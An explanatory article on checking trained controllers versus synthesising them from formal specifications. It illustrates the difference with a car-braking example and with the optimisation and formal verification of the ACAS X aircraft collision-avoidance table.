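# Verifying a Trained Controller or Synthesising One from a Specification

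## What it means to check a controller and to generate one

A controller is a rule that maps the observed state of a system to an action. For example, a car's adaptive cruise control takes the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead and returns an acceleration. Many newer controllers are neural networks, which engineers often train by reinforcement learning, where a controller is called a "policy". The network tries actions in a simulator, a reward function scores the outcome, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. This works well where good behaviour is hard to program by hand but easy to score. It gives no guarantee, though, because a controller with an excellent average score can still crash once in a hundred thousand trips.

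Formal methods, the part of computer science that deals with proofs about how systems behave, offer two remedies. Both start from a specification, a precise mathematical statement of the required behaviour. Verification tries to prove that an existing controller meets the specification. Synthesis computes a controller from the specification. In a train-then-verify approach, engineers train a controller without the specification and then check the finished controller against it.

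### Definitions and origins

The plant is the physical system under control, together with its surroundings. For cruise control that means the car, the road and the vehicle ahead. Controller and plant running together form a closed loop, because each action changes the next state that the controller receives. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write one turn of the loop as two equations:

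u_k = N(x_{k−1}) and x_k = P(x_{k−1}, u_k)

Here N is the controller, P the plant, x the state and u the action.

The simplest specification is a set of unsafe states that the closed loop must never enter. Temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", can express richer requirements. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must keep visiting two offices indefinitely, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once.

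With these words in place, the two tasks differ by one quantifier:

- Verification of a controller π: for every permitted start and everything the environment might do, the run under π meets the specification.
- Synthesis: there is a controller π such that, for every permitted start and everything the environment might do, the run under π meets the specification.

Synthesis came before model checking, the best-known method of automatic verification. In the early 1960s the logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem for digital circuits, which is to find a circuit that satisfies a given logical relation between inputs and outputs. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for verifying computer programs. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France independently developed model checking in the early 1980s. A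 model checker explores every possible execution of a finite model and either confirms that the model meets the specification or returns a counterexample, a run that violates it. At the end of the 1980s Pnueli and Roni Rosner returned to Church's problem, using temporal logic to specify programs that keep reacting to their surroundings. Some twenty years later, roboticists adapted the technique to robot controllers.

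### A car closing on a slower car

A car approaches a lead car that drives at constant speed. The closing speed is v, the gap is p, and the maximum braking is b = 5 m/s². The specification is "always p > 0". *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses the same scenario as its running example.

Full braking takes v/b seconds to bring the closing speed to zero. The average closing speed over that time is v/2, so the gap shrinks by v²/(2b) metres. A collision is avoidable only if p exceeds this distance, which here is v²/10. The states with p ≤ v²/10 form the losing set. No sequence of actions from these states is guaranteed to avoid a violation, even though most of them are not collisions yet.

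Suppose a trained controller holds its speed until the gap falls to 12 m and then brakes fully. To check it, we follow the runs from every permitted start, meaning a closing speed v of up to 12 m/s and a gap p of at least 20 m. All of these starts lie outside the losing set. The smallest gap on each run is 12 − v²/10. At 10 m/s the car needs 10 m to stop closing, which leaves 2 m. The margin reaches zero at √120, or about 10.95 m/s, so the check succeeds for starts up to 10 m/s but fails for the full set. One counterexample is the run from v = 12, p = 20. The car needs 14.4 m to stop closing but begins braking with only 12 m left, so it hits the lead car at a closing speed of 4.9 m/s.

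That start was safe, with 5.6 m to spare. The run crossed into the losing set at a gap of 14.4 m, a fifth of a second before the controller braked. The brakes had been fully on for 1.4 seconds at impact, so the last action was not the one to forbid. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) note in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that, in closed loops generally, the action that caused a violation may lie many steps before it.

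It also shows why the scope of a check matters. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) distinguish step-wise verification, which examines single decisions of the controller without a model of the plant, from multi-step verification, which examines whole trajectories. The trained controller satisfies the step-wise property "brake fully whenever the gap is 12 m or less" in every state, but it still crashes.

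Synthesis works backward from the collision states, those with p ≤ 0. It adds every state from which all available actions lead into the set, and repeats until there are no more states to add. For the car, this gives the losing set p ≤ v²/10. The controller can take any action that keeps the next state outside this set, and must brake fully when no gentler action does. If it acts every T seconds, it may hold its speed for one more period only while p − vT > v²/10. With T = 0.1 and the start at v = 12, p = 20, it brakes at a gap of 15.2 m and stops closing with 0.8 m left. This method needs no training, but the specification doesn't include comfort, so a controller that follows only this rule may well brake at the last possible moment every time.

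The losing set can also serve as a run-time filter, which leaves the trained controller in place and replaces its action when that action could lead to a violation (a component of this kind is called a shield). If the controller proposes to change the closing speed at rate a, the filter computes the state one period ahead:

v′ = v + aT and p′ = p − vT − aT²/2

The filter lets the action through if p′ > v′²/10 and otherwise brakes. From a starting speed of 10 m/s, the filter never intervenes because the trained controller brakes early enough. From 12 m/s, it takes over at 15.2 m. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a safety controller built on the same principle. In one example run, that controller passes the ordinary acceleration request through for 4.15 seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s².

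A local repair changes the trained controller itself, but only where the check failed. One patch would be to brake fully if the closing speed exceeds 10 m/s and the gap is 16 m or less, and otherwise do what the old controller did. With decisions every tenth of a second, a car at 12 m/s begins to brake somewhere between 14.8 and 16 m, which is early enough. A car at 10.5 m/s is still safe but brakes a little clumsily. It brakes at 16 m, releases the brake when it reaches 10 m/s, and brakes again at 12 m. Because a patch can create behaviour that neither the old controller nor the new rule would have shown alone, a repaired controller needs a fresh check.

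### Why "not proved safe" differs from "unsafe"

For the car, a line of algebra gives the reachable set, which is every state the closed loop can reach from the permitted starting states. For most plants nobody can compute this set exactly, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. Kresse and colleagues, for example, cover the current states with boxes, compute an enclosure of everywhere the plant could go from each box before the next decision, and cover the result with new boxes. If no enclosure touches the unsafe set, the controller is safe over the steps computed. If the boxes at some step also fit inside those of the step before, it is safe for ever.

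A verifier is sound if every controller it certifies is safe in the model, and complete if it certifies every controller that is safe in the model. Over-approximation keeps a verifier sound but makes it incomplete. For example, if the original 12 m controller is idealised to brake at exactly 12 m and the starting closing speeds are between 10 and 10.5 m/s, the fastest car needs 11.03 m to stop, so every start is safe. A verifier that uses boxes 1 m/s wide must allow for 11 m/s, so it computes a stopping distance of 12.1 m and reports a possible collision. With boxes half as wide, it proves the controller safe. Splitting boxes is the usual remedy, though Marzari and colleagues note that it can take exponentially many splits.

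Until someone finds a concrete bad run, a failed check can therefore mean either that the controller is unsafe or that the analysis is too coarse. Kresse and colleagues encountered this with a simulated car called Car2D. Its controller produced no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 sampled runs, but their analysis flagged a potential violation after three time steps. The flagged regions might contain rare failures that sampling missed, or they might be an artefact of the boxes. The same limit applies to certificates, which are functions whose properties prove that a closed loop is safe or stable. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, gives a test that proves stability if it finds such a function but permits no conclusion if it finds none.

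In synthesis, any error in the losing set must make it too large, because a losing set that is too small leads to crashes. One that is too large makes the car brake earlier than necessary. It may also include some permitted starting states, in which case synthesis fails even though a safe controller exists.

Verification and synthesis are also both sound only relative to the model. If a wet road cuts the braking deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², the stopping distance from 10 m/s rises from 10 to 12.5 m. The trained controller that was proved safe at that speed then hits the lead car, and so does the controller synthesised from the losing set computed for 5 m/s².

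Assumptions about the environment can cause a subtler failure. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) examines a model in which the gap to an obstacle is always at least the braking distance. This assumption excludes situations in which nobody could stop. But if the model applies it at every control step, it also removes runs in which the controller has driven itself into such a situation. For the 12 m controller, the bad run from 12 m/s is removed at a gap of 14.4 m. The remaining runs contain no collision, so the faulty controller can be proved safe in this model.

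### What each task costs

Complexity theory describes how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size in the worst case. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly.

| Setting | Checking a given controller | Finding a controller |
|---|---|---|
| LTL specification, finite model | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Markov decision process, fully observed | polynomial | polynomial |
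| Markov decision process, partly observed, unbounded horizon | polynomial, for a controller with finite memory | undecidable |
| General hybrid system | undecidable | undecidable, if it needs the exact losing set |
| Plant that copies the output of a ReLU network | undecidable | trivial if a constant output is safe |

PSPACE-complete problems need memory polynomial in the size of the input and, in practice, exponential time. The running time for 2EXPTIME is doubly exponential. For example, 2^(2^5) is about four billion, and 2^(2^10) has 309 digits. The gap arises because a model checker needs only a single bad run to refute a controller, while a synthesis algorithm has to find a strategy. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) defines a strategy as a function from the inputs received so far to the next output, such that every infinite sequence of inputs leads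 to a run that satisfies the formula.

*Reactive Synthesis* (2018) sets out the standard procedure. The algorithm first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a run and accepts or rejects it. This automaton may guess and can be exponentially larger than the formula. Because a controller must act without knowing the future, the algorithm then removes the guessing, which causes a second exponential blow-up. Finally, it solves a game between the controller and the environment on the resulting automaton. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) describes both blow-ups as unavoidable. A model checker can skip the second one. *Synthesis of Succinct Systems* (2012) gives a milder reading of the blow-ups, attributing them partly to LTL being a very compact notation, in which a short formula can describe an enormous system. Writing that system out takes time however one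 finds it.

The difference nearly disappears for a fully observed Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) summarises the results. Evaluating a controller on N states means solving N linear equations in N unknowns. Finding the best controller means solving a linear program with one variable per state and one constraint for each pair of state and action. Both take polynomial time, but N can be large. A grid of 100 speeds and 1,000 gaps has 100,000 states, and every further variable multiplies that number.

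Now suppose that the radar returns only "near" or "far". The controller has to act on its memory of past readings, and the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. Evaluating a controller is still manageable. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, pair each memory state of the controller with each state of the plant. The pairs form an ordinary Markov chain, whose value is again the solution of a linear system. Finding a controller is harder because the best one may need unlimited memory. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, recount that it is undecidable whether any controller reaches a target with at least a given probability, and that approximation does not make the problem decidable. A fixed limit on memory does, though the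 problem is still hard.

So far, checking a controller has been easier than generating one, or at worst equally hard. Neural controllers complicate this comparison. Most verification results concern networks of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function that a linear program can search. But 300 units have about 2 × 10^90 on-off patterns. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in earlier proofs that the one-step question of whether any permitted input can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete. They also showed that it remains NP-complete with one hidden layer and one output. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves hardness for networks with one input and one output. A verifier can search the patterns by branching,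 which takes exponential time in the worst case. It can instead replace the network with a looser approximation in polynomial time, but it then loses completeness, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes.

Typical verification queries are easier than the worst case. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the fastest tool settled thirteen of fifteen queries about an object detection network in two to five seconds each, and no tool settled the other two. But these are one-step queries about a network on its own, and verifying the closed loop is harder.

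### Harder to check than to generate

Exact reachability is undecidable for general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) shows that the closed-loop question is also undecidable for non-linear plants, whatever the controller. Schilling and Zimmermann showed that it remains undecidable even when the plant does nothing and the controller's output becomes the next state.

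Schilling and Zimmermann's proof uses two-counter machines, which are simple programs that can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever stops. They build a ReLU network with three inputs (the line number and the two counters), three outputs and six hidden layers that computes one step of the program. The closed loop feeds the network's output back in as its next input, so it runs the whole program. An algorithm that could always decide whether the loop reaches the state "stopped" would also decide whether the program stops, so no such algorithm exists.

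Generating a safe controller for the same plant is easy. If "stopped" is the unsafe state, a controller that always outputs (0, 0, 0) is safe, because the loop starts at (0, 0, 0) and stays there. Similarly, Korda proves that no algorithm can decide stability for every linear plant under a ReLU controller, but the plant in his proof also just copies the controller's output, so a controller that always outputs zero would stabilise it in one step.

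The asymmetry arises because a verifier has to check the controller it receives, whereas a generator may pick any controller that works, including one with a short proof. Verifying the car's braking rule takes a few lines of algebra, but verifying a network of several hundred units that has learned to brake at about the same moments may require an exponential search, which may end in "unknown".

This argument is about which proofs are easy, not which controllers are good. A car that always brakes is perfectly safe, as Teuber and colleagues point out, but it is useless as cruise control. Learning is appealing because a network can balance safety against comfort, fuel use and not falling behind. A simple safe controller also does not always exist. When the specification is a long LTL formula, even the smallest correct controller may be huge.

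Between the two extremes, an engineer can choose a type of trained controller that is easier to check. Kresse and colleagues use networks that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each, so the verifier doesn't have to bound a network's activations over a continuous region. Teuber and colleagues keep ordinary ReLU networks and split the proof in two. They first prove, without reference to any network, that every controller obeying a certain braking rule is safe for an unlimited time. They then check that the network obeys the rule in every relevant state. This check covers only one step, so it avoids the undecidable closed-loop problem. However, it contains the term v², and standard network verifiers accept only linear constraints, so Teuber and colleagues had to build a tool that breaks such queries into linear pieces.

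## A collision avoidance table optimised first and checked afterwards (ACAS X)

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that warns the crew when another aircraft comes too close and tells them to climb or descend. The established version, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), is a large collection of hand-written rules. Its intended successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of numbers computed by optimisation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, leads the project and also funded a formal verification effort that examined the table while engineers were still changing it.

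ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Its designers produced the table through an optimisation that gives a near mid-air collision a very high penalty and other outcomes lower penalties, and the proofs came afterwards. They didn't generate the table from the specification "never a near mid-air collision", although it would be as precise as the car's "always p > 0".

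### Why engineers gave up hand-written rules

TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and estimates the time to closest approach and the distance by which the aircraft will miss each other. If both are small, it models a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that gives more separation. Over the decades, the developers added many exceptions and adjustments to this logic. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that nobody can now reconstruct the justification for some of these rules, and that a recent fix in one part of the logic had caused unexpected effects in others.

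The rules also assume that pilots follow TCAS advisories. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended on the instructions of an air traffic controller. The aircraft would not have collided if TCAS had detected this and reversed its advisory to the second crew, but its logic did not allow the reversal.

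Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed that engineers concentrate on modelling aircraft, sensors and pilots, and let a computer derive the advisories. They saw a problem for certification, because an engineer may not be able to read the resulting logic. The safety community would have to trust the method that generated the logic, as well as the simulations and flight tests of the product.

### How the table is computed

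The underlying model is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and known probabilities. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) rebuilt an early published version. Its state contains the height difference between the aircraft, their two climb rates, the advisory from one second ago, and whether the pilot is following it. A clock counts down the last 40 seconds until the aircraft are at the same horizontal position. The actions are "clear of conflict", which leaves the pilot free, and advisories to climb or descend at 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min. This version has 4.8 million states.

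In the model, the intruder (the other aircraft) changes its climb rate at random every second, and so does the pilot's own aircraft until the pilot follows an advisory. The pilot's delay is also random. A pilot who receives a first climb or descend advisory starts to follow it with probability 1/6 in each second, so the average delay is five seconds. Early logic assumed that the pilot always responds in the same way. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer when real pilots deviate from that assumption.

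The designers then set prices. A near collision is very expensive. Starting an alert, strengthening an advisory and reversing it from climb to descend each cost much less, and ending an alert earns a small reward. Dynamic programming, which solves such a problem backwards from its end, finds the advisories with the lowest expected total cost. With t seconds to go, the cost of choosing advisory a in state s is

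T_t(s, a) = c(s, a) + E[ min over a′ of T_{t−1}(s′, a′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the immediate penalty, s′ is the state one second later, and E is the average over the possible random outcomes in that second. At t = 0 the table entry is the penalty for a near collision if the aircraft are within 100 ft of each other in height, and zero otherwise. The computer fills in the column for t = 1 from the one for t = 0, then t = 2 from t = 1, and so on. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that the computation takes about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and that the table takes up about 300 MB.

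In flight, the system estimates the current state once a second. This state usually lies between grid points, so the system averages the table's costs at the surrounding points, giving nearer points more weight, and chooses the advisory with the lowest result. It also computes further costs in flight, called online scores, to account for things the table leaves out, such as the ground or an agreement with the other aircraft about who climbs.

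This process does not train a neural network, although other researchers later trained networks to imitate the table. It is synthesis of a kind, since a computer derives the controller from a model, but the designers express their goals as numerical penalties. Suppose a near collision has a penalty of 1,000 and an alert has a penalty of 1. In some state, staying silent leads to a near collision with probability 0.0005, and an alert would lower this to 0.0001. The expected penalty is 0.5 for silence and 1.1 for the alert, so the optimal table stays silent, even though the alert would remove four-fifths of the risk. This is correct by the designers' standard. A pilot who hears too many needless alerts may begin to ignore them, and in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

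The optimisation also produced tactics that surprised TCAS engineers. For example, when the intruder is at almost the same height, the table delays its alert. The intruder will probably drift up or down, and after a few seconds it becomes clearer whether the pilot should climb or descend.

After experts had adjusted the logic over six rounds of tests, ACAS X had 47% less collision risk than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts in simulations. It did worse on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where it issued 38% more advisories. Kochenderfer and colleagues say this is because the model did not include such approaches.

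### Checking the probabilities

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou checked the table with probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability that a run of a Markov decision process under a given controller has a stated property. They wrote the properties in a probabilistic temporal logic. A model checker accounts for every run of the model, including one-in-a-million events that simulation can easily miss. However, their model used essentially the same assumptions about pilots and intruders as the optimisation, so the check could expose bad consequences of the optimisation's penalties but not errors in those assumptions.

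They first computed the probability of a near collision, which was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴ from the worst starting state, 40 seconds out. If the pilot always reacted at once, the worst-case probability dropped to 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times smaller. Nearly all the remaining risk in the model therefore comes from pilots reacting slowly or not at all, and a better table could remove only part of it.

When the pilot responds promptly, collisions are rare and happen only if the intruder manoeuvres awkwardly. In one of the most likely cases, the pilot's aircraft starts 1,000 ft below the intruder and climbs at 2,500 ft/min, fast enough to pass well above it. With 22 seconds left, the intruder starts to climb too. Seven seconds later, the system advises a descent just as the intruder's climb rate begins to fall, and the aircraft end up 100 ft apart.

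Another property concerned cases where the system gives no advisory although the probability of a near collision exceeds 10%. Plots of the table had suggested that this could happen. If both aircraft are level and less than 100 ft apart in height, it is certain to happen from any point in the last 12 seconds or so. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou attribute the missing advisories to the penalties used in the optimisation. Such situations are rare, however, since the probability of getting into one was at most 0.3% from any starting state.

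The third property describes a split advisory, in which the system alerts, withdraws the alert and then alerts again. In one example, the pilot's aircraft descends towards an intruder that also begins to descend. The system advises a climb for two seconds, withdraws the advice when the intruder levels off, and advises a descent a second later. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suspect a loophole in the system's penalties and rewards. Switching directly from "climb" to "descend" incurs the penalty for a reversal. Going through "clear of conflict" incurs the penalty for a new alert but earns a small reward for ending the first one, so the net penalty is lower.

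A split advisory can be defined in one line of temporal logic, but it is harder to penalise in the model. A penalty can depend only on the current state and action, and the state records only the advisory from one second ago, so by the second alert it no longer contains any record of the first. The designers could add a flag for "has already alerted in this encounter", but that could nearly double the size of the table. The automata that synthesis algorithms build from temporal logic formulas include this kind of memory automatically, though it requires extra states there too.

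### A better grid and more collisions

The early table divides height into steps of 100 ft, the same size as the near-collision threshold. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou generated new tables on finer grids and left the penalties unchanged. They expected fewer near collisions, but when they compared the old and new tables on the same fine grid, the new ones gave significantly fewer alerts and significantly more near collisions.

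The optimisation had worked, since the new tables had better total scores. With more precise information, the easiest way to improve the score was to issue fewer alerts and accept some additional risk. A coarse grid also exaggerates danger, which may explain part of the effect. The old table's average near-collision probability was 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ on a grid with 50 ft steps in height, 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ on one with 10 ft steps, and about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ in simulation without a grid. When the estimated danger is lower, fewer alerts reduce risk enough to justify their penalty. The designers had chosen the penalties by intuition, and the resulting balance between alerts and risk held only for the grid they had used.

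Von Essen and Giannakopoulou therefore suggested starting from targets, such as a maximum probability of near collision and a maximum number of alerts, and letting an algorithm search for the prices. Each set of prices yields one optimal table, which has a score on every criterion. Together, these tables mark out the Pareto front, the boundary on which no criterion can improve unless another gets worse. The search runs as follows:

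1. Generate the best table for each criterion alone. The table with the fewest alerts, for instance, never alerts at all.
2. Connect the resulting points. Because the front is convex, any table still missing lies on or beyond the connecting surface, and the prices already tried limit how far beyond.
3. Find the part of the surface with the most unexplored room on the right side of the targets, choose prices that push in that direction, and solve the Markov decision process again.
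4. Stop when enough tables meet the targets, or when the limits show that no controller can.

In one run with two criteria, the ninth table was the first to meet the targets, and all ten tables after it also met them. The problem is NP-complete, so the search has to generate exponentially many tables in the worst case, but the experiments needed little more than a hundred.

With the old table's scores as targets, the search found a table on the 50 ft grid that was at least as good on every criterion and had 14% fewer near collisions. On the 10 ft grid, the new table had 20% fewer near collisions but alerted slightly more often than the old one. Targets are a better input than penalty weights because an aviation authority can state and debate them. But the targets are averages over many encounters, so a table can meet them all and still give disastrous advice in some rare state.

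### Proving which advisories are safe

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, asked whether a near collision can occur if a pilot follows a given advisory from a given state. They worked with the development team on a much larger version of the table, known as run 13, which can issue 16 advisories, including weaker ones such as "do not climb". This table was too large to prove anything about directly, so they first proved a theorem about flight that does not mention the table, and then compared the table with the theorem. Teuber and colleagues later split their proof about neural cruise controllers in the same way.

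The theorem assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn. Because of this, the encounter reduces to a picture in a single vertical plane. Take an advisory to climb at rate v* when the current climb rate, relative to the intruder, is v. The slowest climb that still counts as compliance accelerates at a = g/4 until it reaches v*, then continues at that rate. After t seconds it has gained

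- vt + at²/2, as long as the climb rate is below v*
- v*t − (v* − v)²/(2a), after that

A pilot who follows the advisory is always at or above the height of this slowest climb. The advisory is therefore safe if, at every future moment, either the aircraft are more than 500 ft apart horizontally or that height is more than 100 ft above the intruder. Jeannin and colleagues call the set of states where this holds the advisory's safe region.

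For example, two aircraft fly level at the same height and close at 800 ft/s, and the pilot of one immediately follows an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s). The slowest compliant climb takes 5.6 seconds to gain 100 ft. The horizontal gap must still exceed 500 ft at that point, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft start at least about 4,900 ft apart. If the pilot delays for three seconds, the safe distance grows to about 14,100 ft. The model allows the pilot to accelerate the wrong way at up to g/3 during the delay, so the aircraft could be sinking at 32 ft/s by the end of it and take 17 seconds in all to get 100 ft above its starting height.

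"Clear of conflict" needs a separate safety test because it gives the pilot no instruction. It counts as safe if some advisory would still be safe after one more second of free flight, because the system can issue a new advisory every second.

Jeannin and colleagues proved the theorem in KeYmaera, a proof program for hybrid systems. In their model, the system repeatedly either keeps its advisory or switches to any other whose safe region contains the current state. The pilot then flies in any way that complies, for any length of time. By the theorem, no near collision ever occurs if the encounter starts in a safe region. This holds for all values of the accelerations and delays, so a new version of the table does not need a new proof. The condition "at every future moment" suits a proof but is awkward to evaluate billions of times, so Jeannin and colleagues also derived a version that consists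 only of inequalities and proved the two equivalent.

### Comparing 648,591,384,375 table points

The remaining step was to look up the table's advisory at each grid point and test, with simple arithmetic, whether the point lies in that advisory's safe region. Jeannin and colleagues did this for all 648,591,384,375 points, once assuming the pilot reacts immediately and once assuming a three-second delay.

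| Pilot's reaction | Safe or unresolvable points | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| After three seconds | 633.4 billion (97.7%) | 15.2 billion (2.3%) |
| Immediate | 633.0 billion (97.6%) | 15.6 billion (2.4%) |

A counterexample here is a point where the table's advisory fails the test but another advisory would pass. A point is unresolvable if no advisory passes, for instance because the aircraft are already too close to avoid each other. Unresolvable points resemble the losing set in the car example and are not errors in the table. The published figures combine them with safe points, so 97.7% is not the share of the table that is proved safe. The 2.3% figure is also not the rate at which encounters go wrong, because the grid is denser where danger is greater and many of its points describe situations that aircraft hardly ever get into.

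In one counterexample, the advisory causes the danger. The aircraft approach head-on, 4,000 ft apart, with a closing speed of 180 ft/s. The intruder is 1,200 ft higher and descends at 3,000 ft/min, while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at the same rate. If neither changes course, they reach the same height after 12 seconds, when they are still more than 1,800 ft apart horizontally, and the pilot's aircraft later passes about 1,000 ft above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off after gaining about 155 ft, and the intruder descends to almost that height. A near collision begins about 19 seconds after the advisory, and the aircraft are 67 ft apart vertically when they pass each other.

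The development team inspected the table, found that a major cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and began to improve the components that produce this estimate. Other counterexamples involved missing advisories. In one, two aircraft 17,500 ft apart were closing at 2,350 ft/s and the system issued no advisory for one more second, which made the near collision unavoidable for a pilot with a three-second delay. Jeannin and colleagues sorted the counterexamples into categories, turned them into stress tests for simulation, and reported that discussions with the designers had already led to improvements.

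Several of the simplifications make the comparison too strict. The theorem assumes that the pilot may follow an advisory indefinitely, so advice fails the test even if ACAS X would strengthen or reverse it in time. Jeannin and colleagues say this applies to many of their counterexamples, and they suspect that the region for "clear of conflict" is especially cautious. As with the over-approximations in the previous section, a failed test does not prove that the real system would fail.

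Other simplifications could hide real problems. The model assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that neither turns nor reacts, which excludes any intruder with its own collision avoidance system. The comparison also leaves out the online scores, which can change the final advisory, and a recently added advisory for encounters with several aircraft. It covers only the grid points, but real aircraft are almost always between them, where averaging the costs can select an advisory that is not the best at any neighbouring point. Suppose advisories A, B and C have costs of 0, 10 and 4 at one grid point and 10, 0 and 4 at the next. A is best at the first point and B at the second, but halfway between them A and B both cost 5, so C is best at 4. If C is unsafe, checking the two grid points will not reveal it. Checking whole cells of the grid would solve this, since the safe regions apply everywhere,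 and Jeannin and colleagues outlined a method for doing so.

### An intruder that manoeuvres

The assumption of straight flight is the most serious of these limits, because an intruder in a dangerous encounter has good reason to manoeuvre. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) instead models the intruder as a player who makes independent decisions. The proof then has to show that the pilot has a winning strategy, a way of flying that avoids a near collision whatever the intruder does within set bounds.

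ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration, so the pilot can't copy its moves. If the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to c, the winning strategy for a climb is to accelerate at g/4 + c. The gap then opens at least as fast as it would with a g/4 climb away from an intruder in steady flight, whatever the intruder does, so the old safe regions remain valid. The pilot's aircraft must be able to accelerate harder vertically than the intruder. For c = g/8 the pilot needs 3g/8, which is more than the g/3 that the 2015 model assumes for the strongest advisories.

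In another proof, the intruder can vary the closing speed by turning or accelerating, though it can't turn back to chase. Cleaveland and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that an advisory lasts for ever. In their most advanced models, an advisory only needs to be safe for a limited time, provided that some follow-up advisory is safe from then on. They proved this for an intruder that manoeuvres vertically and left horizontal manoeuvres for future work. The program took 18 seconds to check the simplest proof and 23 minutes to check the one with follow-up advisories and a manoeuvring intruder.

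The new theorem is stronger than the 2015 one in its treatment of the intruder, but it guarantees less to the pilot. The 2015 theorem guaranteed that every way of complying with a safe advisory would avoid a near collision. In the game, the new theorem guarantees only that at least one way of flying will avoid a near collision, and the pilot has to find that way. The new theorem also concerns the safe regions, not any particular version of the table, so it doesn't reduce the number of counterexamples from 2015.

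Cleaveland and colleagues criticise von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model because its intruder moves at random, which they consider implausible. Their own intruder may do the worst possible thing at every moment, which is also untypical. A random intruder is useful for estimating how often things go wrong, provided its probabilities are realistic. A proof against a worst-case intruder can't provide that estimate, but it holds even if those probabilities are wrong.

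### Three ways to put the proof into the system

Jeannin and colleagues wanted a table that was both optimal and provably safe, at least in the most common encounters. They were discussing with the development team three ways to use the safe regions to achieve this.

One option was to build the regions into the optimisation by giving a prohibitive penalty to any advisory outside its safe region. The advantage is that dynamic programming takes later consequences into account. If every advisory will be unsafe in ten seconds' time, the penalty carries back to the present and favours an earlier alert. Jeannin and colleagues point out that this leaves the size of the penalty open, and the experiment with finer grids suggests why that matters. Any finite penalty can be outweighed if an unsafe advisory avoids enough other penalties, and a penalty that is right for one grid may be wrong for the next.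 Removing unsafe advisories from the list of permitted actions would avoid the problem, but the designers would then need a rule for unresolvable states, where the list would be empty. In either case the guarantee would cover only the grid points, and the designers would still have to check the effect of averaging between them.

Another option was a run-time check that would test the table's final advisory against the safe regions and replace it if it failed, as the filter in the car example does. Jeannin and colleagues consider this the cleanest design, with strong guarantees whenever the model's assumptions hold, though it requires an extra component. Because the check would use the aircraft's actual state, it would also catch errors from averaging. Researchers have since tested a proof-based safety controller of this kind with ACAS X. The weakness is that the table would not account for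 the check. Unless the designers added rules to prevent it, a replacement might reverse an advisory that the pilot had just begun to follow, or conflict with the manoeuvres coordinated between the two aircraft.

The last proposal was to add the safe regions as another online score. This would be the easiest to integrate, because ACAS X already combines such scores routinely, and it too would work with the actual state. But if the penalty for an unsafe advisory is too small, the other scores combined can outweigh it, and the system can still select that advisory. If the penalty is large enough to outweigh all the other scores, it could override the one that keeps the aircraft away from the ground.

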